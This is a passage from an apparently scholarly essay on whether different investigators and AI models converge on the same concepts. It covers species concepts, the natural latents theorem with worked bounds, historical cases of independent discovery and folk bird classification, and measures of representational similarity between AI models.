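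Asexual organisms cause a different problem. Every bacterium that divides begins two new lines of descent, so something must tie millions of cells together before they count as one evolving population. Gene exchange might do this, which brings back the biological concept, or competition for the same resources might, which brings back the ecological one. In *Different species problems and their resolution*, de Queiroz separates the question of what species are from the question of which processes produce them, and he does not require any single process. The differences Ereshefsky describes therefore remain, as differences between the causes that hold lineages together. De Queiroz removes the dispute over which trait is essential, but the rest of the pluralism remains in the different ways to interpret "separately" and "lineage".

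### Where to cut, and whether there is a cluster

Two biologists may agree about which populations exist, how they are related and how often they interbreed, but disagree about which level to call a species, and so about where to draw the boundaries. Or they may disagree about whether there are distinct clusters at all, because one of them holds that variation is continuous.

Disagreement about where to draw the lines between species is only weak evidence against convergence. Someone who counts two species of egret and someone who counts one species with two regional forms can translate each other's claims. Biologists already record many of the finer divisions as subspecies, and AviList includes 19,879 subspecies of birds. The translation isn't automatic, since Barrowclough and colleagues estimate that only about half of named bird subspecies qualify as phylogenetic species, and many of the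 others are arbitrary sections of a gradual change. This kind of disagreement does count against the idea that "species" marks one level that every investigator would single out, so other investigators wouldn't have to reproduce our count of bird species as they would the number of protons in a gold atom.

A well-founded denial that clusters exist would be much more damaging, because the groups that investigators recognised would reflect what they happened to sample. The evidence against clusters is strongest when biologists pool organisms from many places, but within one place the groups are usually clear. *Implications of changing species definitions for conservation purposes* traces the everyday idea of a species to the fact that most organisms in any one place breed only with their own kind. People with no training in biology often name much the same local animals as zoologists do. *Does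 biogeography need species* distinguishes this local idea from the species in a global inventory, which are not equivalent units. Likewise, the deep-sea archaea form distinct populations at each depth, which blur when pooled.

The case for convergence on kinds is therefore strongest for organisms that live side by side, because they could merge but mostly do not. Populations on different continents have had no chance to merge, so biologists have to choose how much difference makes them separate species, and they could study the same egrets indefinitely and still disagree.

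## Natural latents: a mathematical condition for a concept to carry over

In the cases so far, historians could identify the surviving concepts only after the theory had changed. Wentworth and Lorell propose a condition that a scientist could check beforehand, which is the kind of test Kyle Stanford demanded of selective realists. If a concept meets the condition, any later theory that predicts certain observations equally well and explains how they are connected must contain enough information to reconstruct the concept.

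### Two modellers and two conditions

Alice and Bob, who might be a scientist today and her successor, each build a probabilistic model of the same world. They observe two things, X₁ and X₂, and assign the same probability to every combination of results. Each uses a latent variable to explain why the observations are correlated. Alice wants a guarantee that the value of her variable will follow from the value of Bob's, whatever variable he chooses.

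A latent variable Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂ if it accounts for everything they have in common. Once someone knows Λ, learning X₁ tells them nothing more about X₂:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

For example, the unknown bias of a loaded die mediates between its rolls.

A latent variable is redundant if someone could work out its value from either observation alone:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

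The colour of a bicycle is roughly redundant across a photograph of it, because almost any small patch of the frame shows the colour.

A natural latent meets both conditions. *A visual guide to Natural Latents* gives the example of a field of short red tulips and tall yellow sunflowers. Height and colour are correlated in the field as a whole but not within either species, so species mediates between them. Species is also redundant, because either trait alone is enough to identify it. Two gardeners might use different names for the flowers and put the boundary between short and tall at slightly different heights, but they would sort almost every plant the same way.

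Other variables meet only one condition. The label "plant", applied to everything in the field, is redundant because it can be known without any observation, but it explains none of the correlation. A full record of each plant's height and colour mediates, but the height alone isn't enough to reconstruct it.

### Why a mediator determines a redundant variable

The central theorem is that if Λ mediates between the observations and Λ′ is redundant across them, then Λ determines Λ′. Either observation alone determines Λ′, so Λ′ consists of information they share. A mediator accounts for all the information they share, so Λ must include Λ′.

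Because Alice's natural latent is redundant and Bob's variable mediates, hers is a function of his. The reverse need not hold, and Bob's theory may describe much that hers leaves out. If his variable is also a natural latent, each is a function of the other, so they differ only in how they label the values.

The theorem also covers approximate cases. The entropy H(Λ′ | X₁) is the average uncertainty about Λ′ that remains after someone learns X₁. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The mutual information I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) is how much the observations still reveal about each other once Λ is known, and it is zero for a perfect mediator. Then

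H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁) + H(Λ′ | X₂).

Wentworth and Lorell state this as the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, where the redundancy error is the larger of the last two terms. They prove it with diagrams, but *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a shorter proof using entropy.

One way to do this is to split the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains once Λ is known into two parts. The first is the uncertainty that would remain if we also learned X₁, which is at most H(Λ′ | X₁). The second is the information X₁ provides about Λ′ beyond what Λ provides. This can come only from information about X₂, which the mediation error limits, or from information about Λ′ that X₂ doesn't provide, which is at most H(Λ′ | X₂).

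The proof also works without probabilities, if one replaces entropy with the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given description. This matters because some philosophers may doubt that it makes sense to assign joint probabilities to the hidden variables of two rival theories.

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the bound with a coin of unknown bias, where all biases are equally likely beforehand. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it 1,000 more times. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The majority result is nearly redundant, because the second batch usually has the same majority as the first. On average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority remain after seeing the second batch, mostly because the coin might be almost fair. The theorem guarantees that the bias determines the majority to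 within 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits. The bound can be tightened to 0.058 bits, because the first batch determines its own majority exactly and one of the two redundancy errors is therefore zero. A direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits.

### An illustration with two groups of organisms

The same bound shows how reliable the evidence for a kind must be. An invented example has two equally common groups of organisms and two traits that are independent of each other within each group. Group membership then mediates exactly between the traits, and the only errors come from identifying the group by a single trait. There is 1 bit to recover because the groups are equally common.

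| Each trait misidentifies the group | Uncertainty left by one trait | Bound on what the other modeller's variable leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time | 0.08 bits | 0.16 bits |
| 5% | 0.29 bits | 0.57 bits |
| 11% | 0.50 bits | 1.00 bit |
| 20% | 0.72 bits | 1.44 bits |

With a 1% error, someone who knew only Bob's variable could guess Alice's group and be wrong at most 8% of the time. With a 20% error, the bound exceeds the 1 bit needed to specify the group, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that Bob's variable reveals anything about it, though it still might.

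Combining traits can restore the guarantee. If 22 traits are each wrong 20% of the time and all independent within a group, eleven can serve as X₁ and the other eleven as X₂. A majority vote within each set is wrong only about 1.2% of the time, and the bound falls to about 0.18 bits. Wentworth and Lorell make the same point about 1,000 rolls of a loaded die, which give a much better bound as two batches of 500 than as 1,000 separate observations. This supports Boyd's view of species as clusters of properties, since many unreliable traits can together identify a group that none identifies alone.

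### Why Alice cannot do with less

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. If Alice wants a guarantee that covers every mediator Bob might choose, her variable must be a natural latent. Bob could use X₁ as his latent variable. X₁ is a mediator because someone who already knows it learns nothing more about X₂ by hearing it again. Alice's variable must therefore be a function of X₁. Bob could also choose X₂, so Alice's variable must be a function of X₂ too, which makes it redundant.

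Suppose that X₁ and X₂ are fair coin tosses that match 90% of the time. Alice uses X₁ to explain the correlation and Bob uses X₂. They make identical predictions, and each variable perfectly mediates the correlation, but knowing one leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the other. The tosses have no exact natural latent, because a function of X₁ and a function of X₂ always agree only if both are the same constant, and a constant can't explain the correlation.

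Few scientists would explain an observation by the observation itself, as Bob does here. A weaker condition might be enough if Bob had to choose from simpler or more explanatory models. Wentworth and Lorell claim the condition is necessary only "absent further constraints", so a concept that fails it may still carry over.

Like Schurz's correspondence theorem, this theorem depends on having more than one way to detect the same hidden property, but it allows for exceptions. It also implies only that the variable carries over, not that the scientist's account of it does. Newtonian physicists could estimate a body's mass from either of two sets of slow collisions. Any later theory that explained why the estimates agreed had to contain that quantity in some form, and special relativity does. But Newton's belief that mass is an amount of matter did not have to carry over. Similarly, the theorem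 could preserve the distinction between metals rich and poor in phlogiston without preserving phlogiston itself.

### Temperature

The main physical example is a gas that has settled to an even temperature in a closed container. Someone who knew the speeds of the atoms in either of two small, well-separated regions could calculate the temperature very precisely, because each region contains so many atoms. A cubic millimetre of helium under ordinary conditions has about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ atoms, and random variation in their energy would change the result by only about 5 parts in a billion. Temperature is therefore almost redundant. It also nearly mediates between the regions. Once the temperature is known, the details of one region add almost no information about the other, because collisions quickly amplify tiny differences in the atoms' motion.

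This fits the history, since physicists kept the concept of temperature when they gave up caloric. But the relation between temperature and the motion of atoms is less simple than the example suggests. Philosophers of physics have long known this, and critics of the natural abstraction hypothesis have used two of their arguments.

One argument is that coarse-graining, which replaces an exact description with a less detailed one, involves a choice. Ludwig Boltzmann defined the entropy of a gas by counting the microscopic arrangements compatible with its large-scale state. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so a physicist must divide the possibilities into cells before counting them, and the laws of mechanics do not determine how to do this. Observers who divide the possibilities differently might get different large-scale variables.

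This doesn't affect the theorem, which applies only after Alice and Bob have settled on their observables. Changing only the size of the cells doesn't affect temperature either, because it adds a constant to the entropy of a gas with a fixed number of atoms, and temperature depends only on how entropy changes with energy. But some divisions differ in more than cell size, so the argument somewhat weakens the further claim that the world contains one set of natural latents, whatever observers choose to distinguish.

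The other argument is that temperature has no single microscopic basis. In a thin gas, temperature is proportional to the average kinetic energy of the atoms. The light inside a hot oven also has a temperature, but light has no atoms, and physicists calculate its temperature from its spectrum. If temperature is a natural latent, it is hard to say which microscopic property it summarises.

The theorem does not need such a property, because f₁ and f₂ can be different functions. If X₁ describes the air in the oven and X₂ the light, the two functions give the same temperature, as redundancy requires. The argument matters more for bodies that have never interacted, because the theorem does not show that the temperature of a gas on Earth and that of a distant star are the same concept. Physicists treat them as the same because bodies placed in contact settle at a common temperature.

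Critics also point out that the standard derivation of a gas's equilibrium state assumes that particles do not interact, although liquids and solids, whose particles do interact, have temperatures too. This assumption and the singular limits between some physical theories are reasons to doubt that the gas is a typical case. Natural latents may therefore be less common than the gas example suggests, but this does not change what follows when one exists.

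A broader complaint is that natural latents restate an old idea in new mathematics. The philosopher Ernest Nagel argued in 1961 that one theory reduces to another when its laws follow from the other's with the help of "bridge laws", which connect their vocabularies. A function that recovers Alice's variable from Bob's resembles a bridge law. However, a philosopher needs both theories to write down a bridge law. The theorem shows that a bridge must exist to any theory of a certain kind, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

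### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem leaves four questions open, and the natural abstraction hypothesis needs a favourable answer to each.

- **Whether a natural latent exists.** An exact one exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and the observations are independent once its value is known. The theorem does not indicate how often this happens, even approximately.
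- **How to divide the world into observables.** Alice and Bob must agree on what counts as X₁ and X₂. If these are two traits of one bird, the natural latent may be its species. If they are the genomes of two chicks from one nest, it may be their parentage. Two biologists could each have a natural latent and still disagree about which grouping matters.
- **What happens when predictions differ.** The bound allows for errors in mediation and redundancy, but the theorem assumes that Alice and Bob predict X₁ and X₂ identically. Scientists usually adopt a new theory partly because its predictions differ. Newton's and Einstein's theories disagree about Mercury's orbit, for instance, so the theorem applies to them only where such differences are absent or too small to matter.
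- **Whether Bob uses the concept.** His variable might be a complete record of every atom in a gas. It would determine the temperature even if he had never thought of temperature. It might also determine Alice's variable only through a calculation that is too long for anyone to carry out.

Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that minds will tend to use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so a system with limited capacity has reason to store it when predicting one observation from another. It is also the largest redundant variable, so a system that must cope with missing or faulty inputs has reason to track it. These are plausible reasons to expect convergence, but the theorem itself guarantees only that the old concept can be translated into the new theory, not that the new theory's users will think in terms of it.

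### Whether abstractions depend on the observer

The essay *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that two minds share abstractions almost entirely because the minds are similar. A system with a colour camera can form the concept of blue, but one with a black-and-white camera looking at the same scene cannot. Memory limits matter too, since a system that could store every detail would have no need to summarise.

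The essay's main example is about goals. In a simple game, a player moves around a board of 36 black or white squares and can change the colour of any square. One player earns points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. Another earns points for white squares around the edge and black squares in the middle. If both must use short programs, the first will probably develop the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "edge" and "middle". The essay concludes that the hypothesis holds only for systems with similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals, which makes it nearly trivial.

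The game shows that goals can create abstractions that are not natural latents. The board starts in a random arrangement. If the colours of the squares are independent, a latent variable has no correlation to explain, and the halves matter only because of the scoring. One reader of the essay added that if both players shared a board, each would have to learn the other's categories to predict the other's moves. The halves would then be part of the world that the second player has to model.

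Wentworth replied to the essay that systems need to share an environment to converge on the same abstractions, but not senses or goals. Different senses can delay agreement without preventing it. For example, people came to use infrared and radio waves although they cannot see them. He said it would count strongly against his hypothesis if systems with different goals failed to converge, provided that their goals required general abilities and the systems had acquired those abilities. A system could do without natural abstractions, for example by simulating every particle, but only with an enormous amount of computation.

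This makes the hypothesis testable in principle but also narrows its scope. A specialised or less capable mind might use only a few of the available abstractions, so its failure to share ours would be weak evidence against the hypothesis. The test would also be circular if critics and supporters judged a mind's general capability by whether it uses the expected concepts.

As critics point out, natural latents depend on what an observer can measure. An observer who wants to know where a particular gas molecule is will learn almost nothing from the pressure. But because molecules collide, predicting its position much later would require impossibly precise measurements, and without them an observer can do little better than use the large-scale variables. Observers can therefore ignore information, but they can't choose what is available to them. Better instruments make more information available,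 so observers who start with different senses have a way to reach the same abstractions.

### Newer results

*A rough and incomplete review* criticised Wentworth's earlier work, and in response he conceded that he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend his results to finite approximations. A later conjecture took more than a year to settle. Wentworth and Lorell had first used a looser definition, now called a stochastic natural latent. Under this definition, once one observation is known, the other must add no information about the latent variable, but neither has to reveal it exactly.

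A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) suggested the example of a bathroom mirror that fogs and skin that gets goose bumps, depending on the temperature. If both change at about the same temperature, someone who has looked at the mirror learns almost nothing more about the temperature from their skin, though they still don't know the exact temperature. Either sign reveals whether the temperature is in the range where the mirror fogs, and that is a natural latent in the strict sense.

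The looser definition gave weaker guarantees of translation, and Wentworth and Lorell abandoned it in their 2025 paper. They conjectured that little would be lost, because wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a strict one should exist with a comparable error. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a flaw in their first proof. In August 2026 Lorell, in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, announced a new proof, which he produced with the help of language models and checked with the proof checker Lean.

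Lorell proved that the total error of the best strict latent is at most 1,771 times the total error of any stochastic one. Other contributors soon reduced the factor to 96 and extended the result to any number of observables. Even 96 is too large for many purposes. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.01 bits, the result guarantees a strict one with a total error of at most 0.96 bits, but that bound is almost useless for a yes-or-no variable. Lorell expects the true factor to be about 2, which would reduce the bound to 0.02 bits.

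Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation addresses a different limitation, that a scientific theory usually contains many related concepts, not just one. It assigns each latent variable to the set of observations it helps explain, and scores a model by how concisely it describes every set. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) gives the example of 36 points that form four clusters, which in turn form two groups. A good model has a variable for the centre of each cluster, one for the centre of each group, and one for the shape that all the clusters share.

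If two such models both get perfect scores, each variable in one is a function of the corresponding variable in the other, together with the more general variables above it. Gillen and Chiang show that agreement between natural latents is the special case with a single latent variable. With many variables the guarantee is weaker, because the two models may divide information differently between a cluster and its group.

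In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) calls his simplest example of a nearly perfect condensation, based on rolls of loaded dice, somewhat artificial and asks for more realistic ones. A random walk, in which someone repeatedly steps left or right by chance, is already difficult. Two modellers might summarise the path by recording the walker's position at different moments. Each can estimate any position in the other's summary from a few in their own, but the positions do not match one to one.

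Eisenstat expects similar trouble in a standard model of a magnet near the temperature at which it loses its magnetism. Regions magnetised in one direction contain smaller regions magnetised in the other, which contain smaller ones still, so no scale stands out. Bacteria that cluster at several levels of similarity may be another such case. If so, two microbiologists could share no groups and still translate each other's classifications.

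## Independent discovery and the possibility of a different science

When two theories share a concept, the later theorist may have inherited it. Maxwell knew Fresnel's work on light, and Einstein required his theory to yield Newton's law. The scientists in the earlier cases were all human, and nearly all worked in one tradition that began in Europe. Their theories may therefore agree because of these shared origins. The same doubt applies to AI models trained on the same data.

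A hypothetical example shows how much independence matters. Suppose an investigator has an 80% chance of arriving at a concept if the world favours it, and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The probability that two independent investigators both arrive at it is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 if the world favours it and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 if it doesn't, so their agreement is 64 times as likely if the world favours the concept. If the second investigator always copies the first, this ratio falls to 8, the same as for the first investigator's result alone. Even a 50% chance of copying reduces it to about 13.

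### A test from evolutionary biology

Biologists have a similar problem. Stephen Jay Gould argued in 1989 that if the history of life restarted from an early point, it would turn out radically differently. His critics cite convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve similar traits. Powell and Mariscal (2015) reply in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment* that such cases count against Gould only if the lineages do not share the constraints that produced the similarity.

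*Anolis* lizards fail this test. On several Caribbean islands they have separately evolved much the same set of forms, each suited to a particular habitat. The sea kept the populations apart, but they all inherited nearly the same developmental process, which may be why they evolved alike. Camera-like eyes do much better, because vertebrates, molluscs and some relatives of jellyfish evolved them by different developmental routes. Many animals use the same gene, *Pax-6*, to start building an eye, but Powell and Mariscal point out that it doesn't determine the features that make the eyes similar. They conclude that a few highly independent repetitions are better evidence than many that share a cause.

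They also ask how specific the similarity is and how common the conditions for it are. Squid and sharks both have streamlined bodies, but only vertebrates have evolved bodies that resemble a dolphin's much more closely than that. The comparison with sharks, ichthyosaurs and dolphins in the essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* is weaker than it looks, because all three inherited a vertebrate body.

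For scientists, the shared constraints include training, instruments, problems and senses. The philosophers Stephen Toulmin and David Hull compared concepts to evolving lineages. Gouvêa and Brigandt discuss both and warn that the choice of metaphor affects the research that follows. Independence is harder to establish for scientists than for distantly related animals, because scientists constantly borrow ideas from each other, while such animals seldom exchange traits.

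### Simultaneous discovery

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently. AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?* gives the total as 148. Kelly (2010) quotes their example of the electric railway, which at least six men claimed to have invented. Ogburn and Thomas asked, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

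The sociologist Robert Merton later analysed 264 cases. He proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, meaning that someone else would have made them if the actual discoverer had not. As *Classics in Historiography of Science* explains, one of his reasons was that later scientists repeated many discoveries by Henry Cavendish that had remained unknown after his death.

In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton cautioned that a discovery is inevitable only under conditions that nobody has properly identified. Historians know who solved a problem, but usually not how many others tried and failed. He also observed that scientists who work far apart respond to much the same social and intellectual forces, and sometimes make the same error independently. Such shared errors are direct evidence of shared constraints, because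 truth cannot explain why several people reach the same false idea.

Multiples can also be common when discoveries are far from inevitable. Suppose many scientists each have a small, independent chance of making a discovery, and that on average one of them succeeds. The number of discoverers then follows a Poisson distribution:

P(k discoverers) = e⁻¹ / k!

This gives a 37% chance that nobody makes the discovery, a 37% chance that one person does and a 26% chance that two or more do. About 42% of the discoveries that scientists made would be multiples (0.26/0.63), even though more than a third of possible discoveries would never be made.

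The observed counts don't fit this formula. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, examined three sets of cases: Merton's, Dean Simonton's list of 1,434, and 880 from a database of protein structures. In each set, a few discoveries had far more discoverers than a Poisson distribution predicts. This suggests that scientists' chances of success rise together, perhaps when a new result or instrument makes a problem solvable.

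Li and colleagues also used citations to find breakthroughs in a database of some 40 million papers. They looked for papers that later authors cited without citing the earlier work behind them, and took this as a sign that the new paper had displaced the old. In 62% of cases, the breakthrough shared a field with the most cited work it drew on, compared with 1.5% expected by chance. They then counted breakthroughs as multiples if they had displaced the same earlier paper. They see the results as support for Merton's claim that discoveries are inevitable. But the method only counts multiples that built on the same earlier paper, so it can't show that people would reach the same concepts from different starting points.

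One of their examples is the structure of DNA, which they say Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling proposed independently of Watson and Crick. But Watson and Crick had seen X-ray results from Franklin's laboratory, so the two groups were not independent in the sense needed here. Another of their examples, computability, is better evidence. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each defined what it means for a procedure to be computable, Church with a notation for functions and Turing with an imagined machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Turing then proved that the definitions pick out the same functions. They had read the same mathematics and were working on the same problem, but their concepts were different enough that the equivalence was a real discovery.

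A case from Japan involves less shared training. Seki Takakazu and Jacob Bernoulli both discovered what mathematicians now call the Bernoulli numbers, which appear in formulas for sums of powers. For example,

1² + 2² + … + n² = n³/3 + n²/2 + n/6,

and the last coefficient, 1/6, is one of them. Seki's work appeared in 1712 and Bernoulli's in 1713, both after their authors' deaths, at a time when Japan allowed very little contact with Europe. Silke Wimmer-Zagier and Don Zagier looked into possible contacts and proposed that the discoveries were genuinely independent. The match is also very specific, since the whole sequence of numbers agrees. It is, however, a result in arithmetic, and it doesn't show that Japanese and European investigators would divide the natural world into the same kinds.

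### Local names for birds

People who have never studied biology can provide evidence about kinds. In 1928 Ernst Mayr collected birds in the Arfak Mountains of New Guinea. He wrote in *A Tenderfoot Explorer in New Guinea*, published in *Natural History*, that the local men preferred hunting birds with bows and arrows to clearing forest. Mayr later recalled that they had 136 names for the 137 species he distinguished, and confused only two drab warblers.

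Jared Diamond studied another New Guinea people, the Fore, in the 1960s. They had 110 names for 120 local bird species, and most of the names matched a single species. He also took several Fore men to an area with unfamiliar birds and asked which of the birds they knew was most like each new one. For 91 of 103 species (88%), they chose the group that ornithologists considered closest. This is a harder test than matching names, because the men had to apply their classification to birds they had never learned names for.

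The match is weaker when researchers include other animals or plants. Ralph Bulmer, who worked with the Kalam people of New Guinea, estimated that about 60% of their narrowest categories for vertebrates corresponded well to zoologists' species. Brent Berlin and his colleagues found a similar figure for plants among the Tzeltal Maya of Mexico: of 471 Tzeltal names, 61% matched one botanical species, 35% covered more than one, and 4% covered only part of one. As with the bird checklists, most of the disagreement was about how finely to divide, and little was about where the boundaries lay.

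Broader categories differ much more. The Kalam group bats with birds but exclude the cassowary, a large flightless bird. Naming also depends on people's interests. Diamond reported that the Fore use a single name for all butterflies, although butterfly species are about as distinct as the birds the Fore name carefully. Bulmer warned that a matching name doesn't show that people regard the group as a natural kind.

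The New Guinea hunters had no training in ornithology, so they did not share that constraint with the ornithologists, but they had the same eyes and brains. Berlin argued that gaps between species are so conspicuous that people notice them whether or not the species are useful. Scott Atran put more weight on the mind. He proposed that humans have a built-in tendency to sort living things into species-like groups and to assume that each group has a hidden nature. He and his colleagues found that American students and Itza' Maya villagers both expected members of the same group to share hidden properties, such as susceptibility to a disease. The students expected this even of trees they could barely tell apart.

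Atran's proposal better explains why people look for species than why they find the same ones. A hunter who expects birds to come in kinds still has to work out which warblers belong together. Shared eyesight might lead people to the same groups, but it has also misled scientists. British colonists in Australia gave familiar names such as "wren" and "creeper" to birds that looked like European ones, and only DNA studies in the late twentieth century proved that the resemblance resulted from convergent evolution.

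Those mistakes, however, concerned families of birds from different continents. The local groups that hunters name also tend to differ in song, nesting and DNA, and they rarely interbreed. A geneticist could therefore identify most of them from DNA alone. The exceptions are species that look alike, such as the malaria mosquitoes. Perception helps determine which groups people notice, but it didn't create the groups in the New Guinea forests.

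### A genetics that began with Weldon

Historians can also ask what a science would be like if an old dispute had ended differently, as Gregory Radick has done for genetics. W. F. R. Weldon, a zoologist at Oxford, was the leading critic of Mendel's early supporters. In 1902 he published a photograph of peas whose colours varied gradually from yellow to green, although Mendel had sorted pea colours into two classes. Weldon thought that the effect of a hereditary factor depends on the other factors present and on the surroundings, so a character that is dominant in one context may not be in another. He believed Mendel's patterns appeared because breeders had removed most of the usual variation from their stocks.

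Weldon died in 1906, aged 46, with his book on inheritance unfinished. Radick holds that the criticisms of Mendel failed through historical accident rather than because of contrary evidence, according to the Institute of Art and Ideas article *Your genes do not define you*.

To explore the alternative, Jamieson and Radick based an introductory genetics course on Weldon's approach (*Genetic Determinism in the Genetics Curriculum*, 2017). The course began with heart disease, which has many interacting causes, and left out Mendel's peas. In 2013 Jamieson taught it in nine lectures to 28 second-year humanities students at the University of Leeds. The comparison group was 28 first-year biology students taking the standard course. Before and after teaching, both groups answered a questionnaire about how far genes determine people's characteristics. Lower scores meant less belief in genetic determinism.

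| Group | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Weldon's approach | −3.87 | −6.75 |
| Standard course | −4.46 | −4.29 |

Only the first change was statistically significant. Both groups improved by about one mark on a 16-question test of basic genetics. Jamieson and Radick acknowledge serious limitations: they did not assign students at random, the courses had different teachers and lengths, and the questionnaire's reliability was well below the usual standard. Later evidence is stronger but concerns a different belief. The University of Colorado describes two randomised trials, with 1,063 school students and 1,001 undergraduates, in which teaching about complex inheritance reduced the belief that races differ in their genetic essence.

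Even a perfect version of the Leeds experiment could not show which concepts biologists would have developed, because it would measure how emphasis affects students' attitudes. The alternative course still covered DNA, chromosomes, genetic maps and dominance, all of which come from the genetics that actually developed. Morgan's group accepted that the environment helps to produce every character, and Weldon thought that Mendel's patterns were informative within limits. In a genetics descended from Weldon's work, Mendel's ratios might therefore have been a special case, much as Newton's laws are in relativity. The case for contingency is good for what textbooks put first, and perhaps for the idea of a "gene for" a trait, but it is weak for the underlying relations.

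### Whether physics could have had other concepts

The philosopher Ian Hacking set a stricter standard for calling science contingent. An alternative science must be as successful as ours, by standards that developed along with it, and must not be equivalent to ours. His main example came from Andrew Pickering's *Constructing Quarks* (1984), which argued that particle physics could have developed without quarks.

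Pickering pointed to neutral currents, interactions in which a neutrino strikes another particle and neither changes its electric charge. In the 1960s physicists had dismissed events that looked like this as the effects of stray neutrons. In 1973, when a promising new theory required neutral currents, they re-estimated the neutron background and accepted similar events as neutral currents. Pickering concluded that the physicists had made a choice that the data did not force on them. His critics answered that the later experiments were better. In 1983 physicists found the Z particle, which carries the neutral current, at about the mass the theory predicted. A physics without neutral currents would have had to explain that result some other way.

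Opponents of contingency usually demand to see an alternative science that works as well as ours. Léna Soler, co-editor of *Science as It Could Have Been* (2015), considers this unfair because developing a rival physics would take thousands of people several decades. She is right that the absence of a rival proves little, but it leaves both sides with almost no evidence, since nobody can rerun the history of physics.

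Quantum mechanics comes closest to supplying a real alternative. In 1927 Louis de Broglie proposed that particles always have definite positions and that a wave guides them. David Bohm developed the idea in 1952, and his theory makes the same predictions as the standard one wherever both apply. James Cushing argued in 1994 that Bohm's theory could have become the standard one if events in the 1920s had gone slightly differently. The two theories differ on what exists, but both use Schrödinger's equation. Bohm's theory is harder to reconcile with relativity, so it may not fully meet Hacking's standard. The case is therefore limited evidence that science could have settled on different objects while still converging on the same relations between them.

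Hacking suggested that the questions scientists ask may be contingent even if the answers are not. The Fore people's single name for butterflies fits this suggestion, as does Weldon's interest in variation that Mendel's supporters set aside.

### The most independent evidence

The bird names are the strongest evidence. The hunters and the ornithologists had no common training or theory, the match extends to more than a hundred separate groups, and DNA provides a check that doesn't depend on human eyesight. Simultaneous discoveries are far more numerous, but in most of them, as with the *Anolis* lizards, the similar results came from a shared starting point. Seki's numbers are as independent as the bird names and match more exactly, but they concern arithmetic. The counterfactual histories rest mainly on judgements about what scientists would have done.

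The bird names support convergence only on local kinds that people can see and have reason to notice. We have no comparably independent tradition with which to test convergence on unobservable things such as genes and electrons.

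## Whether AI models come to represent things alike

Researchers can also look for convergence in AI models by inspecting how each one encodes its input. Developers have trained models on pictures, text, sound and the positions of atoms. But there are fewer independent tests than models, because most models share a few basic designs and learn from data that people collected.

### Comparing two models

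A model turns each input into a long list of numbers, which is its representation of that input. Researchers can't compare two models number by number, because the lists may differ in length and their entries have no common order. Instead they check which inputs each model treats as similar. They pass the same n inputs through both models, list each input's k nearest neighbours in each, and calculate

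overlap = number of shared neighbours / (n × k).

To compare a vision model with a language model, researchers take captioned pictures and give the pictures to the vision model and the captions to the language model. The invented example below uses five captioned pictures and k = 2, and lists the nearest neighbour first.

| Item | Neighbours in the vision model | Neighbours in the language model | Shared |
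|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine | dolphin, salmon | salmon, dolphin | 2 |
| Dolphin | salmon, submarine | salmon, wolf | 1 |
| Salmon | dolphin, submarine | dolphin, wolf | 1 |
| Dog | wolf, salmon | wolf, dolphin | 1 |
| Wolf | dog, salmon | dog, dolphin | 1 |

The models share 6 neighbours out of 10, so the overlap is 0.6. Two unrelated models would score k/(n − 1) = 2/4 = 0.5 on average, so 0.6 is barely better than chance. But if we count only the nearest neighbour, the models agree on four items out of five, an overlap of 0.8 against a chance level of 0.25. The choice of k can therefore make the same two models look almost unrelated or very similar.

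Neighbour overlap ignores how far apart the neighbours are. The most common measure that uses this information is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which takes each model's table of similarities between every pair of inputs and measures how closely the two tables match. Both measures test whether models treat the same things as alike, which is relevant to relations and kinds but doesn't show that a model has explicit concepts.

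### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024 Huh and colleagues named their hypothesis of a shared statistical model after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, pictures and captions are the shadows, and the models supposedly recover more and more of the reality behind them.

They first compared 78 vision models. Those that could do more tasks had more similar representations, while weak models differed from one another. They then compared vision models with language models on captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models, even though the language models had learned only from text. They also cited experiments in which researchers used a simple connecting layer to join the first layers of one network to the last layers of another,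 and the combined network still worked.

Huh and colleagues explained the trend by arguing that every extra task rules out some representations, so fewer remain that would work for a model that can do many tasks. Their argument, like convergent realism, links success to agreement. They also noted that convergence is limited because different senses carry different information. Touch, for example, can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

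The overlap was modest. The test used 1,024 captioned pictures and k = 10, and a later study put the overlap for one typical pair of models at 0.135, compared with about 0.01 by chance. The two models therefore shared, on average, between one and two of their ten nearest neighbours.

### Correcting for the size of the models

Larger models can score higher on similarity for reasons unrelated to convergence. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two. First, the similarity measure CKA gives even unrelated representations a positive score, which grows with the number of dimensions. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models provide 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer models provide 2,304, so deeper models have more chances to get a high score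 by luck.

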